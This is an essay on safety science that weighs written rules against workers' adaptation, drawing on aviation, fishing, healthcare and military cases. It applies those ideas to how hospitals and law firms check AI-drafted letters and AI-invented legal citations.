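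Managers cannot prevent both failures to adapt and bad adaptations just by demanding more compliance or allowing more freedom. People under pressure to comply wait for more evidence before they adapt, and they may not have time for that in an emergency. Giving people freedom to adapt without the skill leads to more bad adaptations. Better judgement can reduce both errors. The same applies to a person reading AI output, who can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. An employer can easily make either mistake rarer by making the other more common.

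Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. The pilots smelled something burning, then saw smoke, and turned towards Halifax, Nova Scotia. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the plane would not be too heavy to land. The captain told the co-pilot not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the crew lost control and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. In Dekker's account, which relies on a Wall Street Journal article from January 1999, the two pilots represent the two models, and the captain kept following a procedure that had less and less to do with what was happening to the aircraft.

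The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* gives strong evidence against that reading. The fire was above the ceiling, where the plane had no detectors and was not required to have any. The pilots thought they had an air-conditioning problem, and the board found that their preparations, including the plan to dump fuel, were consistent with not knowing about a fire. Investigators also calculated that a faster descent would not have saved the plane, even if the crew had begun an emergency landing when they made their first urgency call at 10:14 p.m., 17 minutes before the crash. In *Swissair 111*, Steenblik (2003) quotes the lead investigator, Vic Gerden, as saying that nothing in the pilots' training would have alerted them to a fire in those spaces.

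So following the co-pilot's plan instead of the captain's more cautious one would probably not have saved anyone. The crash still illustrates the double bind, though for a different reason. If the smoke had come from the air conditioning, and the crew had skipped the checklists and run off the runway in an overweight plane, critics would have asked why they did not follow the procedure. Whether people criticise pilots for following a procedure or for departing from it depends on the outcome, which the pilots could not know in advance.

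The case also shows how much adaptation depends on information. The experienced crew could not respond to a fire that they could not sense and their instruments did not detect, just as a nurse cannot correct an AI summary that leaves out an allergy nobody has mentioned. Most of the remedies after the crash relied on foresight. Regulators ordered airlines to remove the flammable insulation and set tougher tests for new materials, and Swissair removed the entertainment system whose wiring may have started the fire. The board also criticized checklists that dealt poorly with smoke, and said that the crew had no procedure or training that told them to search hard for its source. This finding partly supports Dekker, since the written guidance was inadequate, but it also supports people who want better guidance.

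### Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, turned this way of thinking into a general theory. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines Safety-I as a condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-I, people assume that a system either works or malfunctions, and they look for the failed part and repair it or put a barrier around it. Safety-II is a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions, so the aim is for as many things as possible to go right.

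The theory holds that people adjust what they do to fit the situation because time, staff, equipment and information are always limited. Their adjustments are imperfect because the same shortages limit what they know. Most adjustments work, but a few combine with other people's adjustments in ways nobody intended. In Hollnagel (2017), a set of slides on clinical work, variation in performance explains both why everyday work is safe and why things sometimes go wrong.

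Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe an emergency department whose official workflow assumes enough staff and beds for the patients who arrive. When there are too few, doctors order tests early, see other patients while they wait for results, decide who can safely wait and borrow space from other units. These measures keep patients safe on most days, but they may fail even when no person or machine has malfunctioned, because a choice that makes sense in one department can cause problems in another.

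The same paper gives a good example of adaptive practice, in which an experienced secretary in effect wrote a rule and decided when to use it. The secretary kept a personal checklist, which was not part of the job description, for patients who had to change their blood-thinning drugs around an operation. When a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the physician to ask whether it was deliberate or an oversight.

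If success and failure have the same source, a hospital that suppresses variation will lose useful adjustments along with harmful ones. It will also learn little by studying failures alone. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate this with a process that fails once in 10,000 times. Investigators study the one failure closely, but hardly anyone asks how people made the other 9,999 attempts succeed. They estimate that hospital care fails much more often, in a few percent of admissions and perhaps as many as 10 percent, but most of it still goes right.

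Good and bad adjustments are still distinguishable, even though they share a source. One nurse skips a check because a patient is collapsing, and another because the shift is about to end. Both have adjusted to a shortage of time, but a ward would want to encourage only the first. Hollnagel and colleagues think that hospitals can still treat many adverse events in the traditional way, and that the two approaches belong together.

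### Faults that never become accidents

Aviation has the best data on how often people deal with problems before they become serious. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), opens with a story from the Second World War. Military planners wanted to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues think aviation safety analysts overlook similar evidence, because they study accidents and rarely examine the flights on which crews prevented one.

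Crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights, according to a 2013 report by a working group whose members came from the industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator. One of the group's sources was a set of records made by trained observers of what crews did on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world.

A NASA team later turned the 20 percent into a more dramatic number in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for ALPA, a pilots' union that was campaigning against smaller cockpit crews. From 2007 to 2016, jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. If crews handled a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they intervened about 126,000 times per accident. Human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents, so dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error.

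The team called this a thought exercise, and it should be read only as that. It counts every malfunction that a crew handled, including those that would have done no harm if ignored. But it counts only the errors that contributed to an accident, and omits those that did no damage or that a colleague corrected.

Pilots also handle many faults by following written procedures. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, examined 20 voluntary incident reports and found several in which the crew applied a checklist and it worked. The 20 percent figure therefore shows how often a flight needs its crew, but not how often the crew has to go beyond the written procedure. According to Claims Journal (2013), the working group's report warned that pilots may not understand their automated systems well enough to handle a failure when the checklist is missing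 or does not fully apply.

Chandra and colleagues also studied five accidents, including US Airways 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Experienced crews made well-reasoned and timely decisions, while time pressure and a heavy workload affected how crews responded. FAA specialists chose the five accidents as instructive examples, so the accidents cannot show how much experience matters in general. In the incident reports, pilots found it hard to decide when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to divert. The pilots of Swissair 111 had disagreed about much the same decision.

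Holbrook and colleagues also looked for skill on uneventful flights by interviewing pilots and tower controllers and searching flight recordings. On one flight, the crew slowed its descent early and so avoided going too fast at 1,000 feet. An airline that reviews only flights that break a limit would not have reviewed this one. Pilots seldom report such actions because they consider them part of the job.

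The missing data matter when a company wants to automate the work. Uber, which was planning air taxis, pointed out that pilot error is a leading cause of deaths and concluded that moving to full autonomy as soon as possible would be safest. Holbrook and colleagues reply that nobody can estimate the safety of a pilotless aircraft without knowing which dangers pilots now remove. Their point applies to any employer that, before replacing staff with AI, counts their mistakes but not what they prevent. This is a reason to collect the data, but it does not show that people would be safer than automation.

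### The skippers who kept fishing

Fishing relies on adaptation much more than aviation does, and kills about 24,000 people a year worldwide. In the simulation by Morel and colleagues, 34 professional skippers repeatedly chose between safety and production during a fishing campaign. Once they had left harbour, they never gave up fishing, even in extreme conditions and whether or not the catch was good, but they used several expert strategies to reduce the risk. Morel and colleagues conclude that trades run by craftspeople are very resilient, and that this resilience goes with frequent exposure to considerable danger.

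*Understanding and improving safety in artisanal fishing* (Saldanha, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) describes similar expertise among men who fish from small rafts off Ponta Negra beach in north-eastern Brazil. A raft's master must know the winds, tides and waves, find the fishing grounds by triangulation and judge when to turn back. Apprentices learn by going out with a master. When a raft fails to return, other fishermen often go and find it, because the authorities wait 24 hours before searching.

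Yet all the fishermen had capsized at least once, and they remembered two deaths. They sail beyond the official limit of about five miles because fish are scarcer near the coast. They also leave their life jackets tied up or stowed because the jackets get in the way of the work.

These studies support the case for adaptation, since nobody ashore could write instructions for every combination of weather, boat and catch. They also show its limits, because the skippers used their skill to make fishing safer, but never to decide against fishing. A harbour master who closes the port in a storm takes that decision away from the people who lose money by staying ashore. Likewise, a nurse may become very good at working with an unreliable AI alert but have no say in whether the hospital keeps it.

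The simulation is limited evidence because the skippers risked neither their lives nor their income, and they may have assumed that a fishing exercise required them to fish. It also gives weak support to the broader claim by Morel and colleagues that making a system safer always reduces self-managed safety. It shows how experts behave under few constraints, but shows little about what happens to their skill when constraints increase. Ponta Negra is a small counterexample to the claim. Fishermen there began fitting engines to their rafts in 2005, which reduced the number of wrecks, and a master still has to know the winds, tides and sails.

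### When adaptation becomes drift

Fishermen find out quickly when they have misjudged the sea, but in other kinds of work a bad adaptation may do no harm for years. The main objection to relying on adaptation is therefore that the same process behind good unofficial practices also produces a gradual drift into unsafe ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a very cold morning in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage became easier to accept. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance. The people involved did not think they were breaking rules, because they were doing what their colleagues had come to regard as normal. A second seal was supposed to take over if the first failed, but Haavik notes that both depended on the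 weather and both failed.

Scott Snook developed a related theory, practical drift, from the 1994 incident in which US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. People who write rules tend to plan for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units don't depend on each other that closely, so the rules seem excessive and each unit settles into a more convenient version. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly do depend on each other and each still expects the others to follow the original rules. After the shootdown, headquarters sent out new rules in documents several inches thick to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. If Snook is right, adding rules will make them seem even more excessive on most days, and units will start to drift from them again.

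Dekker accepts all this and adds another cause. Managers can easily measure punctuality or customer satisfaction, but not how much safety people have given up to achieve them. He also concedes that people doing the work cannot easily see drift. Mechanics regard an unofficial shortcut as a sign of expertise, whether or not it erodes a safety margin. Staff who gradually stop checking an AI system because it has usually been right may likewise feel competent.

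He argues that organizations should study the gap between procedure and practice before they try to close it. If supervisors simply order people to comply, the shortages that caused the gap remain and the unofficial methods become harder to see. Similarly, after an accident, mechanics stop talking about how they really work, investigators blame whoever broke the rule, and the airline restates the rule and changes little else.

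This advice is good but incomplete. A manager who knows why mechanics skip a step still has to decide whether skipping it is safe. For rare disasters, the mechanics' experience and record can't show whether it is, so somebody has to know what the step was for. Hopkins's practice of tying each requirement to the accident behind it would help, although it belongs to the case for rules.

Dekker also wanted organizations to train people to adapt, though he admitted that nobody yet knew quite how. Pilots in a crisis drop some tasks to concentrate on others, and he saw promise in a proposal by the researcher Goteman that airlines decide in advance which tasks to drop first and have pilots practise dropping them. Woods and others later developed the broader idea of planned support for adaptation under the name "guided adaptability".

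### The trouble with testing it

Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II, but found few studies in which anyone had used it to design a change in health care, test the change and measure the effect. Researchers have mostly described how work is done. Many use Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, which maps the steps of a job and shows how variation in one step affects the others. The maps can be revealing, but researchers who use them often struggle to show that the work then improved. The method's handbook recommends that organizations "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but gives little guidance on how to do so except by constraining what people do, the approach Safety-II was meant to improve on.

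Success is also hard to define. Hollnagel suggests that organizations count the things that go right. Haavik replies that they would first need better ways of describing ordinary work, and reports a sharper criticism from other writers that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once somebody sets the boundary between success and failure. The claim about common causes is also hard to refute, because when people adjust their work, the theory explains the outcome whether or not an accident follows. To be testable, it would have to predict which adjustments will fail, or under what conditions.

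Any theory of safety is hard to test in a very safe industry. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, a single improvement may take six years to show in the statistics, and by then thousands of other things have changed. Researchers have nevertheless measured the effects of rules, as in the Ontario study of surgical checklists, which had a disappointing result, but they have seldom tested Safety-II in a way that could count against it.

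*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* states that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert, and describes a joint NASA and FAA test in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Researchers could use the same approach to test Dekker's advice. They could train some crews to adapt and others only to use the checklist, give both groups faults that the checklist covers and faults that it does not, and count how often each group adapts when it should not and fails to adapt when it should.

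## The case that rules and adaptation must be built together

An experiment of that kind would treat rules and adaptation as two ingredients that an airline can supply in different amounts. The same idea is behind a formula that Amalberti, in *Approaches to Safety*, presents to managers:

total safety = rule-based safety + managed safety

On this view, a craft such as fishing gets most of its safety from expertise, while an airline relies mostly on rules. Amalberti adds that significant improvements in safety always reduce managed safety, the part that comes from expertise.

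### The sum and the trade-off

The formula does not imply the trade-off. Suppose a railway introduces rules that prevent ten accidents a year, but its drivers lose some skill and have three accidents they would once have avoided. The net result is seven fewer accidents. If the rules had instead made the drivers more alert and prevented two more accidents, there would have been twelve fewer, and the formula would fit just as well. Amalberti therefore needs separate evidence that rules reduce skill, even if the two contributions can be added together. The study of fishing skippers that Amalberti cites is weak evidence for this.

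A better argument is about practice. Amalberti describes training in ultra-safe industries as staying "inside the tube", meaning that it covers the operations the organization expects and allows no improvisation. People who have never improvised in training will probably do it badly in an emergency. Besnard (2015), in *Our thoughts on safety culture*, describes a similar effect of automation, drawing on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. As automated systems become more reliable and take over harder cases, operators meet fewer of the unusual situations that used to build their expertise, but they still have to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle.

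Fighter pilots have to switch between following strict rules in peacetime and adapting in war. When a war starts, they can miss opportunities in the first few days because they are out of practice at adapting. When they come home from a campaign, they may go on bending the rules (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016, *Safer Healthcare*).

In all these cases people lose a skill because they stop using it, and an organization can counter that with practice. An airline could keep all its procedures and also train its crews in the simulator on faults that no checklist covers. The extra sessions would cost money and take time, so the airline would still face a trade-off, but the rules themselves would not cause it.

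### Three models and what each can become

Amalberti and the Oxford psychologist Vincent sort dangerous trades into three models of safety and place them on a scale of fatal risk similar to the one in Amalberti's 2005 comparison of industries.

| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to risk | Embrace it, because the work depends on it | Manage it | Avoid it wherever possible |
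| Example trades | Deep-sea fishing, combat, trauma care | Shipping, firefighting, planned surgery | Airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion |
| Place on the scale | Towards 1 in 100 | In between | Towards 1 in a million |
| Who has authority | Individual experts | The team | Regulators and supervisors |
| How people train | By working alongside experts | By rehearsing flexible routines as a team | By practising set procedures, including those for emergencies |

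When a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, authorities grounded aircraft across Europe, so pilots did not need the skill to fly through ash. Trauma surgeons cannot avoid risk by turning patients away. Vincent and Amalberti conclude that the ultra-safe model, which relies on avoiding risk, is the safest but that much work cannot adopt it, so each field should try to be as safe as its purpose allows.

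By one estimate, the best and worst operators within one safety model differ in safety by a factor of about ten. Among French owners of deep-sea fishing boats, fatal accident rates vary by a factor of four. Airlines had 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African countries. These gaps may partly reflect differences in weather, equipment or airports, so they do not prove that a poor operator could become ten times safer. But they make it hard to believe that every significant improvement in safety reduces adaptive skill. A fishing fleet with a quarter of another's fatal accident rate is significantly safer, and better seamanship may be part of the reason.

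Moving to a safer model is harder and usually takes outside pressure. Parts of the chemical industry relied on adaptation until a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to a European directive in 1982. Companies then gave up some flexibility and became safer, as Amalberti's trade-off predicts.

Hospitals contain all three models, and the same team can move between them within a week. An emergency surgery team may work in the high-reliability way on a Tuesday morning, but it has to improvise on a Sunday night with no senior staff or laboratory. Many hospitals also give planned and emergency operations to the same surgeons on the same day, so emergencies constantly disrupt the planned list. Vincent and Amalberti recommend separate teams so that both kinds of surgery can run in a more controlled way. This scheduling rule would also help the emergency surgeons adapt well, because they could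 concentrate on the patients whose care requires adaptation.

Vincent and Amalberti think even the most adaptive team needs a core of procedures that everyone always follows. Hospitals have far more guidelines than their staff can know, and staff follow them inconsistently. Vincent and Amalberti would have each unit identify the few that really matter. Identifying them will be harder if a hospital adds a checking rule for every AI tool it buys.

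### Experts and their accidents

Amalberti also divides managed safety into three levels: professionalism, super professionalism and outstanding expertise. Colleagues admire experts at the highest level as life-savers and role models, but Amalberti points out that these experts take more risks and have more accidents than the average person. Pariès, who also works at the Toulouse foundation, replies in *Is expertise dangerous?* that their expertise does not cause the accidents and that it benefits safety.

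If Besnard's explanation is correct, both of them could be right. Organizations send experts into situations that nobody else can handle, such as the first supersonic test flights of the 1950s. An expert may therefore have more accidents than a novice, even if the expert is safer than the novice would be on the same flight. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare experts with other people on equally difficult cases. An employer faces the same problem if an AI system takes the easy cases and an experienced employee gets the rest. That employee's error rate will rise even if their work is as good as before.

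Besnard identifies another danger, which does come from expertise. Experts can fix on a mistaken understanding of a problem, and their colleagues may not notice the mistake or may not dare to mention it. A team that relies on its best person's judgement therefore needs a way to question it. A rule requiring a second opinion on certain decisions would provide one without depending on a junior colleague's courage to speak up.

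### Plans that people expect to revise

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, argues in the collection edited by Le Coze and Journé that organizations do not have to choose between commanding people and letting them adapt. Many organizations "plan and conform". They write a plan, press people to follow it and blame departures from it when something fails. Woods wants them to "plan and revise" through guided adaptability, in which people start from the plan and change it when events no longer fit it. Managers support them by moving staff, changing priorities and coordinating teams.

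Woods argues that plans and adaptation need each other because a person has to know what normally happens at a given point to notice that something is wrong. A standard therefore helps people spot cases it does not cover, especially when the sign of trouble is something that fails to happen. A doctor who knows that every discharge letter lists the patient's allergies will notice when an AI draft leaves them out, but a doctor who has seen letters in twenty different formats may not.

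Adaptation can also improve the plan, because people's workarounds reveal where it no longer fits the work. But managers have to look for these workarounds. People who adapt well make difficult work look easy, which Woods calls the Fluency Law, so their managers may never learn it was difficult. Pressure to comply hides even more, as Dekker also warned. Woods therefore recommends, much as Hollnagel does, that organizations study the incidents people handled before anyone was harmed. Woods's model is NASA's mission control for the space shuttle, where controllers planned and practised for many faults while expecting the next one to match none of them.

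Woods is closer to Amalberti than this may suggest. He claims growing pressure to comply inevitably makes a system more brittle, meaning its performance collapses quickly when events push it past its limits. But he blames the pressure and managers' excessive faith in their plans, not the plans themselves. If he is right, an organization can have both detailed rules and skilled improvisers as long as it keeps asking whether the rules still fit.

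"Inevitably" is too strong. The intensive care units in Michigan pressed doctors hard to follow the catheter steps, and infections fell. However, those steps dealt with a familiar danger, and Woods is mainly concerned with surprises. His examples of brittle collapse include the Texas energy system in February 2021 and Southwest Airlines at Christmas 2022. Any system that fails badly has gone past some limit, so calling it brittle afterwards explains very little. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure brittleness in advance and check whether it predicts which systems fail.

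### A cycle for writing and revising rules

Woods wants organizations to notice when their plans no longer fit the situation, and Hale and Borys propose a way to revise rules in response. Under their proposal, the people who will follow a rule help write it. Once the rule is in use, they regularly discuss with their immediate supervisors how it is working, and the supervisors take problems to the technical, safety and legal experts who understand the wider system. The rule then changes if necessary, and the discussions continue.

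Each group in this cycle knows something the others do not. The worker knows that the form takes twenty minutes or that the trailers are tied down, while the engineer knows what the rule was meant to prevent. The cycle is supposed to pick up comments like the student's at Texas City. Hale and Borys proposed their framework for others to test in the field.

In another chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection, Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zürich, gives a further reason for involving workers. People resent rules that others impose on them, but if they help make a rule, they limit their own freedom knowingly and for reasons they understand. Grote calls this "higher-order autonomy" and expects it to make people more willing to comply.

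Grote also addresses what kind of rule to write, which should depend on how uncertain the right course of action is:

- An action rule states exactly what to do. It suits situations with little or no uncertainty. If there is slightly more, the rule can leave some room with words such as "if needed".
- A process rule tells people how to find out what to do, for example by collecting certain information or consulting a colleague. It suits situations in which several actions might be right and the person has to choose between them on the spot.
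- A goal rule only sets priorities. It suits situations so uncertain that nobody can specify even the steps for deciding.

People who dislike uncertainty may fall back on routine when the job requires something new, while people who enjoy it may experiment when they should follow the procedure. Grote therefore wants organizations to consider the training and habits of the group that will use a rule, as well as the situation. A goal rule that works for senior surgeons may leave new nurses with no idea what to do.

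### Three rules for checking an AI draft

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the letter that goes to a patient's family doctor after a stay, and a junior doctor has to check and sign it. The hospital could write the checking rule in any of Grote's three forms:

- **Action rule:** Before signing, compare every drug and dose in the letter with the prescription chart, and correct any difference.
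- **Process rule:** Before signing, mark each statement that the family doctor might act on, and find its source in the patient's record. If you cannot find a source, or two sources disagree, ask someone who treated the patient.
- **Goal rule:** Do not send a letter that could lead the family doctor to harm the patient. Accuracy matters more than sending the letter today.

Now the system makes a mistake that nobody at the hospital foresaw. The draft includes a normal result for a kidney scan that the ward had cancelled.

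A doctor using the action rule checks the drugs, finds them all correct and signs, and the mistake goes out. An auditor would find that the doctor had followed the rule. The rule is still useful because it catches wrong doses no matter who is on duty.

The process rule would probably catch the mistake. The doctor marks the scan result, looks for the report, finds none and phones the ward. Nobody had to predict this type of error, because the rule requires a source for every important statement. But the rule takes longer to follow, and it depends on the doctor realizing that a family doctor might act on a normal scan.

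Under the goal rule, the outcome depends on which doctor checks the letter. A doctor who remembers that the scan was cancelled will correct the letter, and the rule supports them if the correction makes it late, but a doctor who has never met the patient will find the sentence plausible and sign, believing that the letter is safe.

A different mistake defeats the process rule too. Suppose the draft omits a biopsy that is still awaiting a result. With no statement to mark, the doctor has no source to look for. The goal rule might prompt a thoughtful doctor to ask what else the family doctor needs to know, but it doesn't indicate where to look. The hospital could fix this by requiring doctors to start from the record, list any tests still awaiting results and check that the letter mentions them.

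That fix shows how the revision cycle would work. One doctor's discovery becomes a step that every doctor follows. After a few years the list may be too long for anyone to complete, so the hospital also has to remove steps, for instance when a new version of the AI system no longer makes the mistake a step was meant to catch. Grote likewise recommends looking for outdated rules and abolishing them.

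The example shows why it is hard to match rules to uncertainty. Before the kidney scan, the hospital would probably have regarded discharge letters as routine and chosen the action rule. Unforeseen errors tend to occur where the people writing the rules thought they understood the work. A hospital that is new to an AI system should therefore assume that its work is more uncertain than it appears. It could use the action rule for doses, where the danger is familiar, the process rule for everything else that matters, and the goal rule to decide what to do when there is no time for both.

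### Constructed safety in six workplaces

If safety develops through writing rules and using them together, as the idea of constructed safety holds, you can't judge how safe a workplace is by examining its rules and its workers' skills separately. A group that repeatedly works out what a general rule requires for particular patients also comes to understand the danger better.

Galey and colleagues describe how people in six kinds of work built rules and adaptation together, through a different process in each. In public works, the process depended on workers and managers knowing about each other's jobs. In hospitals, staff made decisions together, and in the aeronautical industry they examined their safety rules as a group. On the railways, the main task was to fit different sources of safety together across times and places.

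Farmers' exposure to pesticides depends partly on how they actually use the products and equipment. Safety improved when designers and regulators, who never meet the farmers, took account of the situations in which farmers are exposed. At the chemical company, managers, workers, safety specialists, local residents and public authorities took part in the discussion of risk.

These cases support the claim that people can build the two kinds of safety together. They are weaker evidence that doing so protects people better than good rules or good training alone. Galey and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the approach, and they identify what strengthened constructed safety in each. Defenders of rules would ask to compare injury counts in these workplaces with those in similar workplaces that did not use the approach.

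The farming case also matters for AI, because hospitals and companies often buy systems from suppliers who never see them in use. Nurses and their managers can rewrite a protocol, but they cannot change what a supplier's model does. For constructed safety to cover the whole workflow, what the nurses learn must also reach the supplier.

### A squadron's unofficial routines

The most detailed comparison of top-down and bottom-up rule-making in practice comes from a study of a Royal Netherlands Air Force flight squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft. For *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 squadron members about what made their job difficult and how they dealt with those difficulties.

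The answers contained 33 scenarios in which the squadron's goals conflicted. In nearly all of them, following the rules got in the way of safety, productivity or building expertise, and productivity suffered in 30. In 22 scenarios the staff had developed an unofficial routine for handling the conflict, which the researchers call "local ingenuity". For example, crews had to carry many regulations on their iPads and lost time searching for the right one during training. Somebody made a single file with shortcuts to all of them, which was faster and safer and broke no rule.

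Twelve of the 22 routines did break a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible outside the squadron. The researchers then rated how each routine affected the squadron's goals:

| Effect of the 22 routines | Number of routines |
|---|---|
| Improved productivity | 19 |
| Improved expertise | 6 |
| Improved safety or security | 4 |
| Slightly increased the risk to safety or security | 4 |

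The routines mostly helped people get more work done, and their effects on safety were evenly divided. The organization had learned almost nothing from how its staff had adapted. The squadron had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units, and none had become part of the official rules.

The researchers also scored every scenario against 21 characteristics of the top-down and bottom-up approaches that Hale and Borys contrast. In the top-down approach, for instance, exceptions lead to more rules, while in the bottom-up approach newcomers and regulators find it hard to see what the current rules are. The original problems mostly fitted the top-down description, and 18 of the 22 routines fitted the bottom-up one. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that organizations would resolve such conflicts better and more openly if they combined the two approaches.

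The scoring supports that conclusion much less than it seems to. The researchers defined local ingenuity as a regular solution that the official rules did not contain, so it was almost certain to look bottom-up. They had also asked about difficulties, so they heard about rules that caused trouble and not about rules that worked. They chose this squadron because people thought it was good at finding solutions, and they rated safety from the staff's descriptions, without incident records.

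Most importantly, very little passed between the squadron's official rules and its partly hidden routines, so it was not combining the two approaches. The study is good evidence that this arrangement wastes useful ideas and leaves risky ones unexamined. That a combined approach would do better is still a prediction, which the researchers planned to test next.

### Who may depart from a rule, and who reviews it

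The main weakness of the view that rules and adaptation belong together is that it is easy to agree with. Nearly every workplace has some of both, and after an accident a supporter can always say the mixture was wrong. The view can guide people or be refuted only if its supporters specify who may depart from a rule, in what circumstances, and what happens afterwards.

Woods wants managers to guide adaptation and adds that studying a workaround does not mean approving it, but he admits that the methods for redesigning organizations this way are still immature. Grote uses process and goal rules to define how much freedom a person has, and wants organizations to collect examples of "successful" violations. But a violation can succeed by luck, as the shuttle launches before Challenger did, so somebody has to judge whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

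Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues give the clearest procedure. Staff may knowingly depart from a rule within a frame the organization has set, as long as they explain to colleagues and supervisors what they are doing. After the task, a "normative debrief" compares the decision with the goals and the possible risks. It can also reveal whether someone departed from the rule for their own convenience. The researchers found this in only one scenario.

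Amalberti advises managers to do two things that a debrief could miss. At the start of a job, and again whenever conditions change, they tell the team which limits nobody may cross that day. They also record the concessions they make when money or production takes priority over safety, so that they do not put safety second every time. The record helps guard against drift, in which twenty debriefs in a row might each approve a small, reasonable departure from a rule and nobody would notice that the rule had disappeared.

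For the discharge letters, the hospital could add something like this: *The signing doctor may send a letter before tracing its statements if waiting would delay urgent treatment. The doctor marks the letter as unchecked and tells the senior doctor on the ward. The team reviews all such letters within a week, including those that caused no problem. Nobody may send a letter without checking the doses.*

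Reviewing the harmless cases is essential, because a team that looks only at letters that led to harm will put doctors in the double bind that Dekker describes. Judging each decision before anyone learns its outcome would be better still.

Hart and the charge nurse needed an answer within minutes, so a review the next morning would have been too late. The frame therefore also has to specify whose objection can stop an action and who may order something else instead. A hospital might let any nurse pause a treatment that an AI alert has triggered, and require a physician to decide within a few minutes whether to go ahead. That would give Hart's objection official standing, but it would cause some delay whenever the nurse is wrong.

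Supporters of rules can fairly say that all this amounts to writing better rules, with exceptions and someone to enforce them. Leveson would recognize most of it as control with feedback. The remaining difference is how the hospital uses what it learns. Suppose the reviews show that most unchecked letters go out on Friday afternoons, when one doctor covers two wards. A hospital that only enforces its rule will remind the doctors of it, while one that builds safety in the way Galey and colleagues describe will work out with them whether to change the rule, the staffing or the AI system. If a year of reviews has changed none of these, the hospital still has only a rule with an exception.

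## Do written rules about AI output get followed, and do they protect?

The hospital's rule for discharge letters protects patients only if a busy doctor traces each statement before signing. Advocates of rules expect most doctors to do this, while advocates of adaptation expect doctors to stop once the letters have looked fine for a few months. Lawyers, police officers and doctors have worked under written rules about AI output long enough to provide some evidence, although hardly anyone has measured how often they comply.

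Written rules about AI serve different purposes. A hospital may bar staff from entering patients' details into ChatGPT. A court may allow AI drafting but require a check of every citation. A police force may let software suggest a suspect but require a detective to establish whether that person was involved. A screening clinic may assign two readers to scans that an AI system rates as high risk and one reader to the rest.

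### Citations to cases that do not exist

Lawyers were responsible for the accuracy of their citations long before AI. Language models made this harder because they can invent a court case with a convincing name, date and quotation. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some courts have since made the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one set of US court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

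Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. At the end of December 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90 percent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British list reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

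The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin has logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far for the fourth. Part of that fall may disappear, because Charlotin evidently keeps finding old cases. Besides these 1,390 cases, the database now holds 944 decisions from earlier years, over 200 more than it held in total when 2025 ended. Another 86 late additions would bring the third quarter level with the first, although the first may grow too.

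Even a real fall in invented citations reaching judges would not show that lawyers check more carefully. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models, and if models invent fewer cases, the count will drop even if lawyers check no more than before, or somewhat less. More people are also using the tools. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

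Nobody can calculate a rate of rule-breaking from these counts, because the number of filings that relied on AI is unknown. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out inventions that a colleague caught before filing and those that no one noticed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Most of them involve people representing themselves, who have no law firm's policy to follow and no licence to lose. In the spring of 2026, courts usually only warned these people, while many lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200.

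Judges can make the same mistake, and no opposing lawyer reads a judge's order before it takes effect. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose temporary order had cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. The lower court said that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone on the docket, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

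### A law firm's own policy

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later it wrote to the judge to apologize, because the motion contained citations and quotations that an AI tool had got wrong or made up.

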